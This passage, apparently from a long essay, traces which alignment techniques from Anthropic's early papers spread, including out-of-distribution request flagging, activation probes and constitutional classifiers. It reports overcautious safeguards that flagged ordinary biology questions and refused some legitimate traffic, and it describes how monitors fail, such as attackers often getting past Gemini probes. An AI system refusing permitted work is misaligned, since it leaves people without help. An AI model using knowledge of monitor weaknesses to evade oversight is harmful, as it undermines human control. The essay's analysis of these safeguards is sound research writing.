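Anthropic made one pair from each suitable question and got 5.8 million pairs from the whole Stack Exchange network. Even if every new Stack Overflow question got two answers with different scores, the site would need about five years to supply that many pairs at the 2022 rate of new questions, and about 19 years at the late 2024 rate. New programming languages and tools therefore get far fewer votes than older ones did, and a preference model trained on the archive may favour outdated answers about software.

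This is a smaller problem for PMP than it seems. In *WorldPM*, votes on mathematical answers alone worked about as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange, and correct mathematical answers rarely go out of date. The archive already contains more pairs than Anthropic had. A developer could also teach its preference model about recent software with the purpose-made comparisons it trains on after PMP.

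### Restrictions and recipes in order

The dates make it hard to blame lost access for the industry's early neglect of PMP:

| Date | Access to votes | Training of preference models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 | Free copies of Stack Exchange and Reddit | Anthropic proposes PMP |
| March 2022 | No change | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT without PMP |
| Spring 2023 | Stack Exchange pauses its dump; Reddit announces charges and cuts off Pushshift | |
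| July 2023 | The Stack Exchange dump is available again; Reddit's charges begin | Meta reports using a million Stack Exchange pairs, but not in a separate stage |
| July 2024 | Stack Exchange requires a login and a promise about LLM training | |
| May 2025 | Volunteers still republish the dump | The Qwen team reports PMP on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs |

For more than a year after Anthropic's proposal, any developer could download the files Anthropic had used. OpenAI published its training method during that period, so the later restrictions can't explain why it left out PMP. Meta had the votes but used them differently. A developer that lost access to both forums' data could still have used Wikipedia's edit history, which alone had improved Anthropic's preference models in 2021.

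Restricted access more plausibly explains why companies did not return to PMP later. *WorldPM* appeared in May 2025 with the best evidence yet that the technique worked, and Reddit sued Anthropic the following month. A company lawyer would have had good reason to object to a new project based on forum votes, even votes from a different site, and developers had little reason to contest the objection because AI labels were so cheap.

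## What happened to the other techniques in the same papers

Losing access to forum votes could only have affected PMP, because Anthropic's other proposals did not need votes. Those proposals came from the same researchers within the same four months, so if some of them spread while PMP did not, the reasons must lie in the techniques themselves or in the alternatives they competed with.

### Flagging unusual requests

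Bai and colleagues mostly relied on training to make their assistant refuse harmful requests. In a side experiment, they tried to screen out such requests before the assistant answered. Anthropic's filter learned only from ordinary requests, without the examples of what to block that filters normally learn from. It measured how far each new request was from those ordinary ones. The researchers thought the same method could keep a coding assistant from answering questions unrelated to coding.

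As a language model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took one layer's activations for every request in their helpfulness data and calculated the mean, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. A new request with activations x gets the score

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

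This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight if ordinary requests rarely deviate in that direction. Suppose there are two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A request at (2, 2) scores 4.4 and one at (2, −2) scores 40, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean, because the two activations usually rise together.

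Anthropic's improvement, the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the score that the request would get if the activations were uncorrelated:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ_diag keeps only the variances. In the example, subtracting 8 from both requests' scores leaves −3.6 and 32. The new score therefore measures how far a request departs from the usual relationships between activations. It worked better than the plain distance at every layer and model size Anthropic tested.

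The researchers measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The best layers of the largest model reached about 0.85 without any harmful examples.

With ten harmful examples, the result rose to 0.94. For this version, Anthropic replaced the distance with a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the products. The researchers copied the ten examples until there were as many of them as ordinary requests, and left the language model unchanged. Even the smallest model reached 0.86 this way, so ten labelled examples made up for a 4,000-fold difference in model size.

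Neither figure is good enough for a product. If the scores of harmful and ordinary requests follow bell curves of equal width, the areas translate roughly as follows:

| Area under the curve | Harmful requests caught if the filter rejects 0.1% of ordinary ones | Ordinary requests rejected if the filter catches 95% of harmful ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.94 | 19% | 29% |
| 0.99 | 58% | 5% |

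The test may also have been too easy. Anthropic collected the harmful requests from workers whose task was to provoke the model and the ordinary requests from workers who wanted help, so the two sets of requests probably differed in tone as well as subject.

### Trained classifiers and probes

Anthropic's later safeguards learn from labelled examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes language models trained to recognise dangerous requests and responses. They cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to less than 5%, and larger training sets made them more robust. Anthropic trained them on synthetic data, so it no longer had to wait for people to supply harmful examples. The scarcity of such examples had been the main reason to use the 2022 method.

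These classifiers were expensive. The first system added 23% to the cost of running the assistant and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their new system starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the assistant's own activations:

chance that the exchange is harmful = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

The weights w and the constant b come from training. Anthropic trained the same kind of linear classifier on ten examples in 2022, but this one uses every layer at once, is trained on a large labelled set, and averages its output over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it.

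A probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the assistant has already calculated. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier for a second check. Together they flagged 0.05% of requests and used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on all traffic.

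The savings are better established than the gain in security. People hired to attack the system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an older system. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would reveal one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

Google has also put probes into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their best probes matched a classifier built on Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes performed poorly on kinds of input missing from their training data, such as very long prompts, until the researchers changed the design. Attackers who adapted to the probes still often succeeded. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a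 cheap topic filter followed by a more expensive classifier.

The fairest test gives both methods the same activations. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a relative of the Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to ordinary requests, with a detector trained on labelled jailbreaks. On openly harmful requests, the trained detector scored between 0.986 and 0.999 for all four models. The distance method scored 0.34 lower on a Llama 3 model but only 0.04 lower on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. All four models' activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these requests, but the distance method used it well only on the Qwen model. The gap may keep shrinking as models grow, as Anthropic's results also suggested, but four models from different families are weak evidence for that.

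A few researchers still argue for learning only from safe examples, since a classifier trained on known attacks may miss new ones. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) used about 40,000 safe requests to measure whether a new text has the neighbours typical of a safe request. Measured by area under the curve, their detector beat every trained classifier on five of six sets of toxic text, but did so on only two of six sets of harmful requests and attacks.

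The results on toxic text are less impressive than they look because several of those datasets are social media posts and comments, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant. A detector could do well just by telling a tweet from an instruction. Ganguly and colleagues also tested the relative Mahalanobis distance, the basis for Anthropic's own version. It scored 0.36 to 0.48 on the attacks, worse than guessing, but they applied it to a small text-comparison model instead of an assistant's activations.

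*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses the distance to support a classifier. It calculates how far each input lies from both the safe and the unsafe examples that the classifier learned from, and flags the input as a new kind if both distances are large. The system therefore treats unusual inputs as ones on which the classifier may be unreliable, which is more defensible than treating every unusual request as harmful.

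False alarms remain a problem even with trained safeguards. When a safeguard in Claude Fable 5 flagged a biology question, the system switched to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports an update that cut these switches by about 85%, with far fewer on everyday questions such as how to interpret lab results. A filter that rejected unusual requests would tend to block the specialists who most need a capable model.

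Trained classifiers replaced the 2022 distance method because they detect harm better at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The ten-example version was close to what companies now use, but it was probably not the source of their methods. Google's researchers credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio.

### Context distillation

Anthropic's first assistant was an ordinary language model with a 4,600-word prompt. Two researchers wrote the prompt without much planning. It consisted of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, but Askell and colleagues found that prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour anyway.

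Fine-tuning a model on the prompt does not have the same effect as showing it the prompt. A model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that sequence learns to count, but it has no reason to begin a new text with 64. Context distillation trains the model to act as if it had just read the prompt:

loss = D(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

C is the prompt, X is some other text, p₀ is the original model and p is the model in training. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that RLHF also uses to penalize drift. The original model receives the prompt followed by the text, while the model in training receives only the text, and training brings its probabilities for each next token closer to the original's.

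For example, the prompted model might give the word "Sure" a probability of 60% where the new model gives it 20%. If all other words are grouped as one alternative, the loss is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8), or about 0.38. The loss is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities.

Anthropic ran its largest model with the prompt on a mixture of ordinary pretraining text and Stack Exchange questions and answers. For each token, it stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely choices and the combined probability of all the others. It then trained models of every size to match these probabilities, so the small models learned to imitate the largest one. In the second paper, this took 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining.

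At the larger sizes, the distilled models wrote toxic text about as rarely as the prompted ones. However, crowdworkers in the 2021 trial slightly preferred the prompted models. Distillation did better than fine-tuning on the prompt, but most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers also gave both kinds of model a short prompt. Its main benefit was saving space in the context window, which mattered less as windows grew.

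By December 2022, Anthropic had stopped using context distillation as a step before RLHF, but other developers found new uses for it. For Llama 2, Meta put a short instruction to be safe and responsible in front of prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, collected the model's answers, and fine-tuned the model to give those answers without the instruction. Meta kept a new answer only if its safety preference model scored that answer above the original.

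OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to reasoning models. A model reads OpenAI's written safety rules along with a request, then reasons about which rules apply and answers. OpenAI removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

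Both companies used ordinary supervised fine-tuning on text that the prompted model had written, so they did not need to store probabilities as Anthropic had. Prompt distillation, a method from Kujanpää, Valpola and Ilin (2024), stayed closer to the original loss. It teaches a model the contents of a document by training it to answer questions as it would with the document in its prompt.

In all three cases the prompt contains something worth keeping permanently, such as safety rules or new facts. Anthropic's prompt mainly showed the model how an assistant talks, which the company taught more thoroughly with RLHF a few months later.

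### Reinforcement learning without a supervised stage

OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human-written responses before reinforcement learning. Anthropic applied reinforcement learning directly to the context-distilled model, and Bai and colleagues described their whole procedure as somewhat simpler than OpenAI's.

Anthropic's language models still needed some preparation before reinforcement learning. Without a prompt, they were very unlikely to keep to a dialogue format or stop at the end of their turn. Reinforcement learning can only reward good responses that the model sometimes produces, so the starting model has to be a passable assistant already.

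Anthropic's training runs support this view. For much of training, the assistant's preference score rose roughly in proportion to √D, where D is the assistant's divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. If training changes the model's probabilities by a small amount δ, the score changes in proportion to δ but D changes in proportion to δ². The score gain is therefore proportional to √D, so doubling the gain requires four times the divergence.

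The researchers took this as a sign that the model changes little during most of RLHF training. They also conjectured that in this range RLHF mostly makes existing good behaviour more frequent and does not teach new skills. If so, the quality of the starting model matters a good deal, and supervised fine-tuning is a straightforward way to improve it.

Most developers kept the supervised stage, including Meta for Llama 2 and Llama 3 and Ai2 for Tülu 3. Bai and colleagues had shown that a developer could train an assistant without this stage, but they had not compared assistants trained with and without it, so their paper gave no evidence that skipping it would improve the result. Strong models could also later write the examples cheaply, which removed most of the savings from skipping the stage.

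The idea partly returned in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained language model, without human-written examples or context distillation. It used automatic checks of the answers and their format instead of a preference model. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

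However, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on several thousand worked examples. A supervised stage seems unnecessary for learning to solve checkable problems, but still useful for making the output readable. Anthropic's 2022 assistant got some of that readability from its distilled prompt.

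### Fresh comparisons and best-of-N

Weekly retraining had the best experimental support of anything in the two papers. It addressed a problem with preference models, which learn from the responses of an older, weaker assistant. As the assistant improves, its responses become unlike anything in the training data and harder to tell apart from each other. Bai and colleagues' final preference model picked the response that workers preferred in 74% of pairs from the first assistant, 70% of pairs from best-of-N sampling, and 67% of pairs from the RLHF models.

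Weekly retraining kept the preference model's data up to date with the assistant. RLHF tends to make a model's responses less varied, so the researchers collected data from several versions of the assistant at once.

The resulting assistant clearly beat the earlier ones in Elo scores, but it was also trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. The researchers therefore ran a controlled test. They trained one assistant on about 44,000 comparisons from the first model only, and another on the same number split equally between the first model, best-of-N sampling and the RLHF models. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

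The test covered only helpfulness, but it is good evidence that better responses make better training data. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly retraining, though, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-N sampling. Training an assistant on equal parts of the first two sources would have shown how much the RLHF data added. Anthropic also noted that its crowdworkers had probably improved during the project, which may also have made the later comparisons more reliable.

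There is also a theoretical reason to collect fresh data. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) derived a limit on how far an assistant trained on a fixed set of n comparisons can fall short of the best possible one. The limit is proportional to √(C/n), where C measures how poorly the data cover the responses the best assistant would give. If C is 100 times larger, the same guarantee requires 100 times as many comparisons.

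Ye and colleagues argue that C is probably enormous for language models. In Anthropic's RLHF runs, the trained assistant became more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely as the starting model to give its typical responses. Such responses would almost never appear in data collected from the starting model. The formula only limits the worst case, so it doesn't prove that training on fixed data must fail, but it fits Anthropic's experience.

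Best-of-N sampling, which chooses the best of N responses, changes the assistant's behaviour less. Its divergence is about ln N, which is 2.8 for Anthropic's usual N of 16 and 4.2 for an N of 64. A divergence of 25 would require an N of about 70 billion. Best-of-N needs no further training and can't become unstable, but it was slow enough that crowdworkers complained about the wait, and Anthropic raised their pay.

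Both techniques spread widely. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches and trained Llama 3 in six rounds. It also used best-of-N during training, fine-tuning the assistant on the best responses instead of choosing among many responses every time a user asked something. This moves the extra computation to training, so users get an answer at normal speed. For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 responses to a prompt.

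This doesn't show that Meta took either idea from Anthropic. OpenAI had already used best-of-N to choose answers in WebGPT in 2021, and the InstructGPT paper noted that its process could be repeated with new comparisons.

### What the survivors had in common

The size of the original effect poorly predicts which techniques lasted. Weekly retraining had a clear benefit and spread, but context distillation also found new uses, even though crowdworkers had judged it slightly worse than a prompt. The need for special data doesn't fully explain which techniques lasted either, because the distance method needed only ordinary requests, which every developer has. It failed because a better detector was available and the data for that detector had become easy to produce.

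Ease of use fits the cases better. Best-of-N and repeated rounds of training use the same assistant, preference model and comparisons as ordinary RLHF, only more often, so they need no new loss or additional kind of model. Context distillation originally required a new loss and stored probabilities, but Meta and OpenAI adopted it in a form that required neither. Harmful-request detection also lasted in a simple form, as a linear classifier applied to activations the assistant has already produced.

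PMP was much more awkward to use because it needed outside data, special labels, a second loss and an extra training stage. Meta and the Qwen team used forum votes but left out parts of the method.

The techniques that remained in use also work better as language models improve. A stronger assistant writes better candidates for best-of-N, gives workers better responses to compare, and follows a prompt more faithfully before distillation. Each new generation of models therefore made these techniques more valuable. The forum votes used for PMP did not improve, while other sources of preference data did.
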